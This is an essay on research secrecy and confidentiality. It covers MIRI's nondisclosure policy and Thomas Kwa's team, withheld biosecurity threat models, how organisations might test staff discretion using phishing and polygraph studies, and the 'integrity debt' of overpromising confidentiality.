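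Kwa's strongest evidence is that secrecy delayed useful feedback. The team eventually described its research to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' for it to expect easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. That criticism didn't depend on any dangerous detail, and the team could have heard it in the first few months.

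Besides secrecy, Kwa blames the team's inexperience, difficulty communicating with Soares, and a schedule that had the team talking to him for about four hours a day in only one week out of six. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in 2023, considered the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and thought that communication problems had roughly halved its speed.

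MIRI's income held up better than Soares had feared. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, and it decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser, partly because support was already strong. More than two-thirds of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. A large foundation can ask for a private briefing before it gives, but someone donating $100 has to rely on public information. An organisation that keeps its research secret may therefore maintain its income but depend on the judgement of fewer people.

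Secrecy did the most harm where nobody could tell which ideas it covered. Members of Kwa's team understood that they couldn't share Soares's ideas outside the group without his approval, but the team's whole purpose was to learn his way of thinking. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have had to work out which of his ideas theirs came from. Secrecy may have let them talk more freely with one another, but Kwa says the need to trace their ideas strongly discouraged them from sharing anything with outsiders.

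Soares disputed this account of the agreement. In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he said that the team's promises of privacy were to its leader, Vivek Hebbar, and to Hebbar's judgement. Soares had tried several times to explain this to the whole team, perhaps without success. If he is right, the researchers were more secretive than anyone had asked them to be. Kwa later added that Soares had demanded silence in only a couple of cases, and that in practice the team had preferred to consult Soares.

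Secrecy inside MIRI began before the 2018 policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that staff were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, since a truthful answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their own work to an executive, who could connect them with anyone doing something similar. Taylor learned almost nothing about the secret projects. Her post is mostly about mental illness in and around the organisation, and commenters strongly disputed her view of its causes. But her account of the rule is a specific claim, and Kwa had heard former employees complain about compartmentalisation.

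A rule against asking about colleagues' work protects secrets but undermines one of the main advantages of a closed institute. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the appeal of a central organisation where the best researchers can share dangerous ideas with each other but not with outsiders, and argues that MIRI hadn't lived up to this. An institute that also restricts sharing between its own projects loses outside criticism without getting the full benefit of internal collaboration, and its executives become responsible for noticing every useful connection.

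### Whether the secrecy was worth it

Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious, and gave rough estimates when a commenter asked what evidence had justified the caution. He guessed that Soares's way of thinking had a 15% chance of being useful for making AI more powerful. If it was useful, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if members talked to many people but didn't publish. The chance that it would be both useful and spread was therefore about 2% with care and 7.5% without, a difference of about five percentage points. Earlier in the project, Kwa would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which raises the difference to about 16 points.

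These figures leave out what the team would have gained by talking more, so they don't settle whether it should have. Suppose solving alignment would do ten times as much good as spreading the ideas would do harm. Talking freely would then be worth a five-point risk if it raised the team's chance of success by half a percentage point, which outside criticism might well have done. If the good and the harm were equal, openness would have had to raise the chance of success by five points, which is a lot to expect for a small and inexperienced team. Soares's position was milder than many readers assumed. He thought it possible that some of his ideas could speed up AI if he worked on them, but noted that most ideas don't work.

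The larger research programme ended sooner. In December 2019, MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others looked for something new. MIRI kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default as well.

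This failure is weak evidence about whether secrecy was a mistake, because the programme was likely to fail either way. Suppose it would have had a 5% chance of success in the open, and that secrecy either made no difference or cut the chance to 3%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after the failure, raise their probability that secrecy did harm from 50% to about 50.5%. Kwa's story about Shlegeris is better evidence, since it shows a particular mistake that earlier openness would probably have corrected.

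MIRI also lacks a good comparison for judging how secrecy affected its research. It published some work during the same years, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing agents, but it warned that its public work was unrepresentative. It had published much more before 2017 without solving alignment, and in 2020 its leaders were pessimistic about most of other groups' proposals. If secrecy did prevent harm, nobody could observe the benefit, because it would be an AI advance that didn't happen. MIRI could still learn something by showing its abandoned research to a few trusted outsiders and recording how quickly they found the problems.

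Soares didn't know whether the research had failed because MIRI did it badly, because the subject was too difficult or because the underlying theory was wrong. That uncertainty became more important when MIRI changed its strategy. In 2018 it had accepted the drawbacks of secrecy partly because it was leaving outreach to others, but by 2024 it had made policy and communication its priorities. At the end of that year MIRI (2024) said that alignment research had gone far too slowly, and that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI.

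MIRI has published long arguments for this conclusion, and it attributed its new strategy to slow technical progress and the public's unexpected interest in AI risk, without blaming secrecy. But a policymaker who wants to check how hard alignment is can't examine MIRI's largest recent attempt to solve it. The attempt's failure supports MIRI's warning much more if the problem is extremely difficult than if MIRI carried out a good idea badly. The nondisclosure policy protected the research from misuse, but it also prevented the public from using the failure as evidence.

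### Secret threat models in biosecurity

Many biosecurity researchers withhold their threat models, detailed accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. Critics within effective altruism, a movement that funds some of this research, say this damages the field's judgement. Outsiders can't check whether the field is working on the right problems, and newcomers can't learn how senior researchers reached their conclusions. Newcomers also can't easily learn what they are allowed to ask, because even experts disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss.

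As a result, the critics say, many newcomers settle on a short list of projects that everyone considers safe to discuss, such as protective equipment and killing airborne germs with ultraviolet light. Those may be excellent projects, but a newcomer who works on them because senior people approve adds no independent check on whether they are. Secrecy also makes it harder to compare risks. Someone deciding whether to work on pandemics or AI needs to know how likely each is to cause extinction, but researchers consider the most relevant pandemic scenarios too dangerous to describe.

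Losing independent judgement can greatly raise the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed. John Maxwell, in another comment on MIRI's policy, argued for having several AI safety teams because they are unlikely to all overlook the same fatal flaw. If three people each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw and judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is about 3%. If two of them adopt the third's opinion, the chance is 30%, though to outsiders it still looks as if three people have agreed.

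Secrecy also affects public advice, such as recommendations to stockpile respirators. Buying one high-end powered respirator for each of 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so the stockpile would cost $8 billion a year before storage. Assuming for illustration that it would prevent $10 trillion of damage in a catastrophe, it would be worth buying only if the annual chance of such a catastrophe were above 0.08%. A government might reasonably ask how advocates estimated that chance, and they may be unable to answer fully. Critics say that officials and scientists outside the movement have become suspicious of recommendations whose reasons they can't see.

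Defenders of secrecy argue that a threat model can be instructions, or at least a list of ideas worth trying. In biosecurity, as Manheim pointed out, even a public discussion of how to prevent something may prompt a malicious person to look into it, much as official warnings did with al-Qaeda. A mistaken priority wastes money but can be corrected later, whereas nobody can withdraw a published description of a new weapon. Defenders can also point out that good checking needs a few well-informed critics more than a large audience.

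This is a strong reason to keep attack methods secret, but it doesn't justify all the silence in the field. At least one biosecurity grantmaker has acknowledged that other obstacles limit what funders publish, including the time writing takes, relationships with possible donors, and concern about public image. Funders could remove many of those obstacles without revealing any threat. Researchers could also openly debate less sensitive subjects, such as how to maintain the international norm against biological weapons.

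The critics suggest several improvements that would keep dangerous details private. Senior researchers could write a manual on what not to discuss, answer newcomers' questions on a private hotline, or run a closed online forum with vetted members. The hotline would be the easiest to start, but newcomers would learn to consult authority more often. A forum would do more for independent judgement because members could argue about the reasons for secrecy, though each new member might leak information. When a group seeks public money, a government could appoint reviewers with security clearances to examine the threat model and publish only their estimate of the risk. The public would then have to trust the reviewers instead of the group asking for the money.

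### How much AI research should stay private

Some people in AI safety would extend this caution to nearly all ideas about AI. They think researchers should judge an idea by whether it helps alignment more than it helps make AI powerful, and that few ideas pass. Far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into making it safe, and a slight change to a safe design may make it dangerous. They would avoid even mentioning many published ideas, because drawing attention to an idea can itself be harmful (an "attention hazard"). They think alignment researchers should share their work only with trusted colleagues and accept slower progress.

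The test is sensible, but the number of people on each side doesn't determine the result. A large and wealthy field is also more likely to find an idea by itself, so publication may bring the discovery forward by only a few weeks, whereas a small field might have waited years. And as MIRI's experience with logical induction suggests, people who build AI often ignore theoretical work that alignment researchers care about. Nearly total privacy therefore makes most sense for findings that AI companies could use immediately and wouldn't soon have made themselves. Such findings are a small part of alignment research.

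A related proposal would bar researchers from sharing what they learn from colleagues if anyone else in the field considers it dangerous, even if the researchers themselves disagree. One critic asked why someone who learns about Alice's research from Alice should have to defer to Bob, who has nothing to do with it. The rule would extend the problem of spoiling to a whole field, and the people who could show that Bob's worry was mistaken might never hear about the work.

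As a compromise, Kwa suggested doing his kind of research in public until the results became impressive, then going private. A commenter objected that outsiders could deduce the secret from what was already public. Kwa replied that they could in theory, but that machine-learning researchers don't follow up everything they could deduce, so withholding the first impressive paper would still matter. The compromise would have given his team early criticism at little risk. It suits research that advances gradually, but offers little protection against a single, sudden dangerous insight.

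Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats different kinds of openness separately. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the long term, sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors around the time someone builds advanced AI. A developer with a narrow lead can't adopt a safety measure that causes delay and still stay ahead, so a closer race could make winning incompatible with being careful. He was more favourable towards openness about safety methods and a project's goals, because it can help everyone be careful and lets outsiders judge what a project is for.

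His distinction doesn't solve MIRI's problem, since MIRI feared that its safety insights would also be scientific advances. But it does show that an institute can be much more open about some matters than others. MIRI could keep a mathematical result secret and still explain what the project was meant to achieve, what would count as success and when the project would end.

The case for openness is that mistakes in secret work tend to go unnoticed. Computer security researchers have debated this for decades. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports a broad, hard-won consensus against relying on the secrecy of a system's design to protect it, and considers what AI researchers can learn from that history. The lesson applies most directly to safeguards, because a company that keeps their design secret prevents honest outsiders from finding weaknesses that determined attackers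 may find anyway. It applies less well to a method for making AI more powerful, because criticism may improve the method without making anyone safer.

An institution can also become attached to secrecy that is no longer useful. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* argues that secret organisations often do well at first and gain a good reputation when their early successes become public. Their later decline stays hidden, so supporters keep trusting them and nobody sees a reason to open them up. The essay recommends treating secrecy like "a powerful but addictive stimulant", for emergencies only. MIRI is a partial exception, because it announced within about two years of adopting the policy that its secret research had largely failed. But only MIRI's leaders could have made that announcement, and a less candid organisation could have kept reporting steady progress.

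Researchers who withhold something can still explain why, as the 2026 study of chatbots and biology did. When people disagree about whether a hazard is real, they could use a procedure like the one Navaie proposed that year. Kwa's team could have used it to raise doubts about Soares's restrictions, and a newcomer to biosecurity could use it to challenge a senior colleague's silence without first disclosing the suspected hazard.

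## Testing whether staff can keep confidences

A programme officer who has agreed to all the terms of a confidence may still let it slip at lunch. Arnold thinks employers rarely check whether staff can keep confidences. People have asked him to sign non-disclosure agreements without finding out whether he had the skills to honour them. He has also seen organisations invite confidential reports to a department without having tested its staff for discretion when hiring them. An organisation that promises confidentiality without such checks builds up what he calls integrity debt.

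Most people don't check their own record either. Arnold has almost never heard anyone say how many confidences they received in the past few years and how many they leaked. He admits leaking at least one important confidence, and he didn't count the ones he kept. One of his readers couldn't remember ever leaking something they had been told was secret, but had sometimes passed on news without realising that the person who shared it wanted it kept quiet. The reader didn't count these as failures to keep a secret, though the people who had shared the news might have.

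### The parts of the skill

Arnold regards discretion as a skill that people can learn, separate from good intentions. He used to give his thoughts on a topic before remembering that some of what he knew was private, and he improved with practice. The skill has several parts, and a person can be good at one and bad at another.

Arnold says noticing when a conversation might touch on something sensitive is "much of the battle". Once he notices, he can slow down and think before each remark, or steer the conversation elsewhere. Another reader, who claims to be very good at keeping secrets, has most trouble recognising information that will turn out to be confidential when nobody has said so yet.

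People who know an organisation from the inside also have to remember which facts about it are public. Arnold knows at least two people who keep two mental pictures of such an organisation, one containing only public facts, and draw only on that one when they talk to outsiders. He hadn't got this to work himself.

Deflecting a question without lying takes different abilities, and a direct question leaves less time to use them. Even a hesitation can give something away, so someone suggested to Arnold that both people pause more often throughout a sensitive conversation. One reader who considers lying wrong is good at deflecting with true statements, but can't be sure of hiding that a secret exists.

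Finally, people have to judge who talks to whom. A researcher who would never tell a funder about a colleague's plans may tell the funder's flatmate. Leaving out names isn't always enough, because a description of someone's behaviour can identify them more easily than the speaker expects. For this reason, one of Arnold's readers interrupted someone at a sports club who had begun describing patients' behaviour.

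### Asking about a candidate's past

The easiest test is to ask job candidates how many confidences they have held and how many they have leaked. A candidate who reports no leaks may have an excellent record or may never have counted. The best secret-keepers also can't cite their best examples, because the existence of a secret is often part of the secret. After Arnold's talk, one participant asked, for this reason, how anybody could trust a person who claims to have kept secrets before.

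One reader describes their weaknesses instead of claiming to be discreet. Their three-year-old can read and sometimes asks about a phrase on the screen when other people are in the living room. The reader also finds it hard not to laugh at things they read. If a secret seemed to concern a third party and there was no time to ask permission, they might decide for themselves whether to tell. An interviewer learns much more from such an answer than from "yes, I'm very discreet", because it is specific and the candidate gains nothing by inventing it.

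People can also outline their confidentiality commitments. Kave, who works at Lightcone, says publicly that they have made confidentiality agreements and can't reveal much about them, including who the other parties are. Habryka writes in his LessWrong profile that he has signed no agreement whose existence he can't mention. He calls this statement a canary, meaning that readers should become suspicious if it disappears. These statements show that Kave and Habryka have thought about what they owe to whom, but not how often they let a confidence slip.

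An interviewer can observe discretion directly by asking candidates about their last job and seeing whether they disclose a former employer's secrets. This test is informative mainly when a candidate fails it. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of candidates are careless, and that 40% of careless candidates give away something they shouldn't in an interview, compared with 2% of careful ones. A candidate who gives something away is then 87% likely to be careless. A candidate who doesn't is still 17% likely to be careless, down from 25%, because most careless candidates also give nothing away in the interview.

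The interviewer should ask only ordinary questions and stop a candidate who starts to reveal too much, because an organisation that tries to draw out other people's secrets encourages the behaviour it wants to avoid. The interviewer should also avoid favouring the candidate with better stories, since a discreet applicant from an AI company may have to describe two years of work briefly and without interesting details.

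References have a similar weakness, because a referee usually knows about the secrets a candidate shared with them but not the ones the candidate leaked to others. The most useful referee may be someone the candidate has refused to tell. In the comments on *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, one person confirmed that Habryka keeps many secrets from them, including some that nobody had explicitly called secret, and said they found this frustrating. This is evidence that he can withhold information from someone close to him who wants it, although the commenter couldn't say whether he had told anyone else.

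### What a clean record shows

Even a perfectly honest and complete record proves less than most people expect. Suppose a candidate has held ten confidences and leaked none, and that each had the same chance *p* of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^10

If *p* were 26%, a clean record would happen about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard of 95% confidence, the record rules out leak rates above 26% but nothing lower. In general, the highest leak rate that *n* clean confidences leave open is

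1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large. To show that someone leaks less than 5% of what they hear takes 59 clean confidences, and to show that they leak less than 1% takes 299. At one confidence a week, the second figure would take almost six years.

The limit of 26% is the highest leak rate that fits the record, not the most likely one. Someone who first considered every leak rate equally likely would expect a candidate who had kept ten confidences to leak about 8% of the time. That is still too high for an organisation that intends to tell the candidate dozens of secrets.

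The calculation also assumes that every leak is discovered. But the person who leaked may not notice, the person who heard may say nothing, and the person whose secret was leaked may never learn why a funder lost interest. If only half of leaks are discovered, the limits double.

| Confidences with no known leak | Highest leak rate left open if all leaks come to light | If half do | If a quarter do |
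|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | no limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 38% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 12% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

In the top right cell, a person who leaked all ten secrets would still have a 6% chance of an apparently clean record, so such a record cannot rule out any rate of leaking.

An employer who rejects everyone who admits to a leak will end up hiring people who don't keep track of their leaks. Arnold imagines someone saying that they received ten pieces of private information and accidentally leaked two. By the same standard, that person's leak rate could be as high as 51%, which looks twice as bad as the rate for a candidate who reports none. But the person who admits to two leaks has been counting, and the other candidate may not have been.

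An organisation can learn about its staff as a group faster than it can learn about any one of them. If 30 employees each keep ten confidences, and any leak would have been discovered, the 300 clean results show that their average leak rate is below 1%. But one of them could still be someone who leaks a quarter of everything they hear, because ten kept confidences are too few to rule that out. One such person can matter more than the average, as in the earlier arithmetic of shared secrets.

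### Small secrets, rehearsals and marked information

Because records contain so little evidence, an organisation may want to create its own. Ben Pace pointed out after Arnold's talk that small secrets are often the only way to check whether someone is reliable, because outsiders don't hear about the large ones. A manager can tell a new employee about next month's office move before telling them about a hazardous result. This gives the employee practice, and a leak would do little harm.

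The method is better at detecting carelessness than malice. Someone who plans to sell a valuable secret has good reason to guard the worthless ones first. Some honest people gossip about an office move because nobody would be hurt, but would take a dangerous finding very seriously. A manager who sees an employee gossip about the move learns that the employee doesn't respect confidentiality labels, which is useful to know, but doesn't learn how the employee would handle the finding.

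Rehearsed scenarios can test the parts of the skill that require quick thinking. One of Arnold's readers works for a company whose staff must take formal classes, with tests and mock presentations, before they may speak in public on its behalf. Its more general training consists of an annual video that the reader calls stupid, some web pages and some posters. A research institute could copy the mock presentations cheaply. A colleague could play a friendly scientist at a conference who has guessed half of a made-up secret and wants the rest. An observer would note whether the employee deflects truthfully, reveals the secret by changing the subject too abruptly, or panics and lies.

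Rehearsals show how well staff can keep confidences when they know they are being watched. They are much worse at showing whether staff notice when a conversation turns sensitive, because participants already expect it to. The organiser can partly fix this by hiding two sensitive moments in an hour of ordinary conversation about public work. A rehearsal also can't show whether an employee who skilfully deflects a stranger's questions will do the same with an old friend late at night.

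Managers can trace leaks that happen outside any exercise by marking documents. A manager gives each person a slightly different version, perhaps with the examples in a different order. If a passage turns up elsewhere, the differences show whose copy it came from. That person may not be the leaker, since they may have lent the copy to a colleague or lost it. The mark also disappears when someone retells the contents in their own words, which is how researchers usually leak things. The method also works only if the manager sees the leaked version.

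Planting a false story instead is a bad idea in existential-risk research, even though a false story is easier to recognise when it is retold. If an employee leaks a planted story that the institute is short of money, funders and job applicants may act on it. True but unimportant facts are safer, and using them doesn't require the manager to lie.

### Results from security training

Existential-risk organisations have published very little about testing their staff. Conjecture remarked in 2022 that very few posts on its forum had tried to turn discussion of hazardous information into a policy people could follow. It also assumed the leak rates in its own calculation. No organisation in the field appears to have published a measured leak rate. Some may test staff privately and prefer not to reveal how, but outsiders have no reason to give them credit for it.

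The best measurements of a similar problem come from computer security. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. Clicking a link is different from telling a secret, but both mistakes happen when a busy person fails to notice that a routine exchange calls for care.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Every employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page, while the others saw one of four kinds of training. Training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and more than half of the training sessions ended within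 ten seconds. How recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference to their failure rate.

The trial also shows that passing one test is weak evidence that someone will pass later ones. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, so roughly half of the people who passed the first test failed a later one. The difficulty of the test mattered far more than the training. A fake message about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. An institute that tests discretion with an obviously nosy stranger could get a similarly low failure rate without learning anything about how its staff behave with someone they like.

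Other studies disagree about whether training helps. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) gave training to half of its participants and found that 801 of them clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, though its design did not fully rule out other explanations, such as seasonal changes in who was at work. Ho and colleagues' trial deserves more weight than this result because its control group received the same emails in the same months. The 2025 study also reports that, during hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the people who fell for the emails, so each newcomer was about three times as likely to be fooled as a longer-serving colleague. If discretion follows the same pattern, an organisation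 should rehearse with new staff before it gives them access to secrets.

Tests are worth using to pick out individuals only if the same people tend to fail repeatedly. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people, but they estimate that a click, together with the training page it triggered, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Four out of five people who failed once still passed the next test, so a manager who took away access after one failure would usually be taking it from someone who would pass next time.

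Reporting was a much steadier habit. Employees who had reported one fake email to the security team reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who hadn't. An organisation worried about leaks might therefore learn more by tracking who reports mistakes and near misses than by counting slips. After a real leak, it also needs prompt reports more than anything else.

### Vetting and polygraphs

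Governments rely on formal vetting for their most sensitive posts. Investigators check a person's history and talk to people who know them, looking for debts, divided loyalties, lies on the application form and anything a blackmailer could use. This can identify people with a motive to betray a secret, but it is poorly suited to finding loyal scientists who talk too much. An institute of 30 people could also rarely afford to do it well.

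The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, found that it can distinguish lies from truth well above chance, but far from perfectly, when the questions concern a specific incident. The Council called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak". Fear of being disbelieved produces the same bodily responses as lying, and some people can learn to control theirs.

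Screening ordinary employees is harder still, because there is no particular incident to ask about. The examiner has to ask a broad question, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. A scrupulous employee who once said slightly too much at a dinner may feel dishonest answering no, even if they broke no rule. The review found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. A polygraph also can't detect a leak that the employee never noticed.

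The review illustrated the trade-off with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

| How the examiners set the test | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| To avoid accusing loyal staff | 41 | 2 | 8 |

With the first setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. In an institute with one deliberate leaker and 29 honest employees, about five of the honest ones would fail, and the leaker would have a one in five chance of passing. The review concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It added that the test might still deter leaks and prompt confessions because people believe in it. However, it warned that officials who believe in it too may relax other precautions.

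In August 2026 American military investigators used polygraphs to look for whoever had told journalists about missile shortages caused by the war with Iran. They tested 50 members of the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's planning and advisory staff. The Express Tribune's *High-ranking US military officials subjected to polygraph tests over information leaks* (2026) cites a CBS News report that nobody failed the questions about leaking. The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026) reports that polygraphs are routine in security clearance checks but rarely used on this scale in leak investigations.

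The result doesn't show whether the leaker was among the 50 people tested. At the review's first setting, about eight of 50 truthful people would have failed, so the absence of failures suggests the test was closer to the second setting, which eight out of ten liars would pass.

Most private institutes in the United States can't use the polygraph. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) explains that Congress banned lie detectors in employment but exempted government agencies. Before the ban, according to an estimate given to the Senate, 400,000 workers a year suffered some penalty after wrongly failing a test.

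### Whether staged tests are fair to staff

The most realistic tests require deception. Somebody has to pretend to be a curious friend to find out how an employee treats one. Staff who discover this may feel that their employer set a trap for them, and may then suspect every outsider who takes an interest in their work. That would harm researchers who depend on outside criticism. Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI was already reluctant to talk to outsiders, even though nobody was testing the team.

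Even fake phishing emails, which are far less personal, cause some resentment. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which included interviews with 25 employees, found that phishing exercises could leave staff with misunderstandings and overconfidence, and noted that security professionals see the exercises as a potential source of conflict. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees viewed the exercises favourably, as a chance to learn and stay alert, but those employees had volunteered to talk. They also cite research that found the exercises added stress and fatigue.

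Telling staff in advance that tests occur removes much of the objection. Employees in the hospital trial knew that they would receive fake emails but not when, and their employer assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. An individual email could still fool them, but they had not been misled about whether their employer ran such tests. The tests were still useful despite the warning, since more than half of the employees eventually failed one. The trial had no group without a warning, so it can't show how much the warning changed people's behaviour.

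The assurance about jobs is harder to get right. Staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the results are too noisy to justify firing anyone. But Hydari and colleagues found that employees who engaged with the training page after a click were more likely to repeat the mistake than those who dismissed it, possibly because failing without consequences emboldened them. Pages that made an emotional appeal or urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed the tendency to click again. An institute could similarly talk with staff who fail a test about how a real leak would have affected the person who confided in them, without letting the result affect their pay or promotion.

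Advance notice doesn't excuse every kind of test. An employee who agrees to receive fake enquiries from strangers hasn't agreed to a false friendship, or to a colleague inventing a personal crisis to see whether the employee will tell others. Under a fair policy, the institute would tell staff in writing what sort of approaches to expect, who will see the results and how soon the tester will reveal the pretence. Rehearsals with a colleague involve no deception, so an institute should try those first.

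If testers count only leaks as failures, an employee can get a perfect score by refusing to discuss anything, including work the institute has already published. Half the questions in a test should therefore have public answers, and an employee who won't give them should lose as many marks as one who reveals a minor secret.

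## Promising more confidentiality than can be delivered

Arnold says that an organisation that promises confidentiality without testing its staff builds up integrity debt, which it will have to pay down "sooner or later". The idea gets only a few sentences in a post about everyday secrets. It is a more serious charge than carelessness, because it implies that the organisation has done wrong before anything leaks.

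### The argument behind integrity debt

Someone who is told "this is confidential" relies on that promise and says things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. According to Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* (2011), a short summary of the philosopher Sissela Bok's views, Bok thinks a pledge of silence creates an obligation because the person who makes it gives up part of their freedom of action.

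An organisation that promises confidentiality does so on behalf of other people. A director can promise to keep a story secret herself, but she can't guarantee that the three colleagues who will also read it will be discreet. Their contracts may forbid them to talk, which gives them a reason to be discreet but doesn't make them good at it. If the organisation has never found out whether they are good at it, it has no grounds for its assurance. It has then wronged the person it assured even if nothing leaks, just as an insurer that sets aside no money for claims cheats its customers even in a year when nobody claims.

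Suppose a report of misconduct goes to four members of staff, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it private, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is

0.95^4 ≈ 0.81

Suppose the researcher making the report believes a leak would do ten times as much harm as the report would do good. Reporting is then worthwhile for her only if the chance of a leak is below 10%. She takes "confidential" to mean a risk of about 1%, so she reports. If she had known the risk was 19%, she would have said nothing. The promise led her to take a risk she would have refused, even in the roughly four cases out of five where nothing leaks.

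"Sooner or later" is about right for an organisation that handles such reports regularly. The chance that at least one has leaked is 56% by the fourth report and 87% by the tenth. An organisation that receives only one report will probably never have one leak, so "debt" is slightly misleading there, and "uninsured risk" is closer.

The easiest way to reduce the risk is to show reports to fewer people. A single reader who is 95% reliable protects a report as well as four readers who are each almost 99% reliable. But with a single reader, nobody else can tell whether that reader is ignoring reports, and people have no one else to send complaints about the reader to.

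### Whether "confidential" only means reasonable effort

One could reply that no sensible adult takes "confidential" as a guarantee, and medicine supports this. *Confidentiality*, an introduction to a themed issue of the American Medical Association's ethics journal, reports that nearly all the issue's contributors considered confidentiality essential to the relationship between patients and doctors, and nearly all admitted it had never been absolute. On this view, the organisation has promised only to try, and it keeps that promise even if each of four people succeeds only 95% of the time.

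This is a fair description of many promises between friends, but an organisation that prints the word on a form has less excuse. The journal's contributors know where the exceptions are, but their patients may not. People harmed by a leak also tend to remember the promise as strict, whatever they assumed beforehand. The researcher can't negotiate the wording of a form, while the organisation could have chosen a weaker word, so the organisation should be responsible for the ambiguity.

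A claim of "reasonable effort" can also be false. An organisation hasn't made a reasonable effort if it has never trained or tested the people who read its reports, or considered how many people need to read them. The reply works for a careful organisation whose staff occasionally slip, but not for the one Arnold describes.

Organisations have a motive to promise too much confidentiality. Bok (1983), in *The Limits of Confidentiality*, observed that accountants, bankers, social workers and a growing number of other professionals had begun to claim a duty of confidentiality like that of doctors and priests, partly to support their claim to professional status. A young research institute may be tempted to do the same, since the promise makes it look serious and requires no immediate effort.

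Arnold's argument would be too demanding, however, if it required proof. For four readers to keep a report private 99% of the time, each would have to be about 99.75% reliable, and one person would have to keep nearly 1,200 confidences without a leak to show that. No institute will ever have that evidence, but it can promise things it controls. It can say that two named people will read the report, that both have practised answering awkward questions about such reports, and that it will ask before showing the report to anyone else unless the law requires disclosure. This wording will put some people off, which is a loss if they know about something dangerous. But some of them will be people like the researcher in the example, whom a stronger promise would have misled.

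### Promises that discretion can't save

Training and shorter distribution lists help when staff lack skill. Some promises would fail even if every employee were perfectly discreet.

The law may require disclosure. In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* (1990), Bok described how American states differed over what lawyers should do if they suspected a client of child abuse. Some states had reporting laws that overrode the client's confidentiality, while in others confidentiality still prevented the lawyer from reporting. Lawyers in different states therefore could not honestly have made a client the same promise. Bok adds that this variation left lawyers unsure of their responsibilities, and an institute with offices in two countries could easily be just as unsure. One of Arnold's readers would raise legal duties in every conversation about the terms of a secret. An organisation can usually look these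 duties up before it promises anything, so it has less excuse for overlooking them than for misjudging a colleague.

Promises can also conflict with each other. Suppose a foundation promises one grantee to keep its finances private, and promises another to warn it of anything that threatens a project the two grantees share. If the first grantee runs out of money, the foundation can no longer keep both promises. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of promises, because *n* promises make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Forty promises make 780 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 500 chance of conflicting, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one conflict would be 79%.

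Need-to-know rules make conflicting promises harder to spot, because the employee making a new promise may not be allowed to know about the old ones. Someone has to keep the full list and check new promises against it. At Conjecture, the coordinator could have done this for research secrets, but few organisations seem to have anyone who could do it for confidences.

Finally, a secret can affect someone's decisions even if they never mention it. Suppose a programme officer learns in confidence that an institute's best scientist is about to leave, and then has to vote on the institute's grant. If she has promised not to use the information, she has to vote as if she hadn't heard it. But she can't reliably work out how the application would have looked to her otherwise, or whether she would have grown suspicious by herself and asked the right question. She could withdraw from the vote, but her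 colleagues would wonder why.

The officer hasn't told anyone anything, so more practice at keeping quiet wouldn't help her. She can honestly promise not to disclose the information, but she shouldn't promise not to use it when she already knows she will have to make a decision it bears on.

### When nearly everyone has broken a promise

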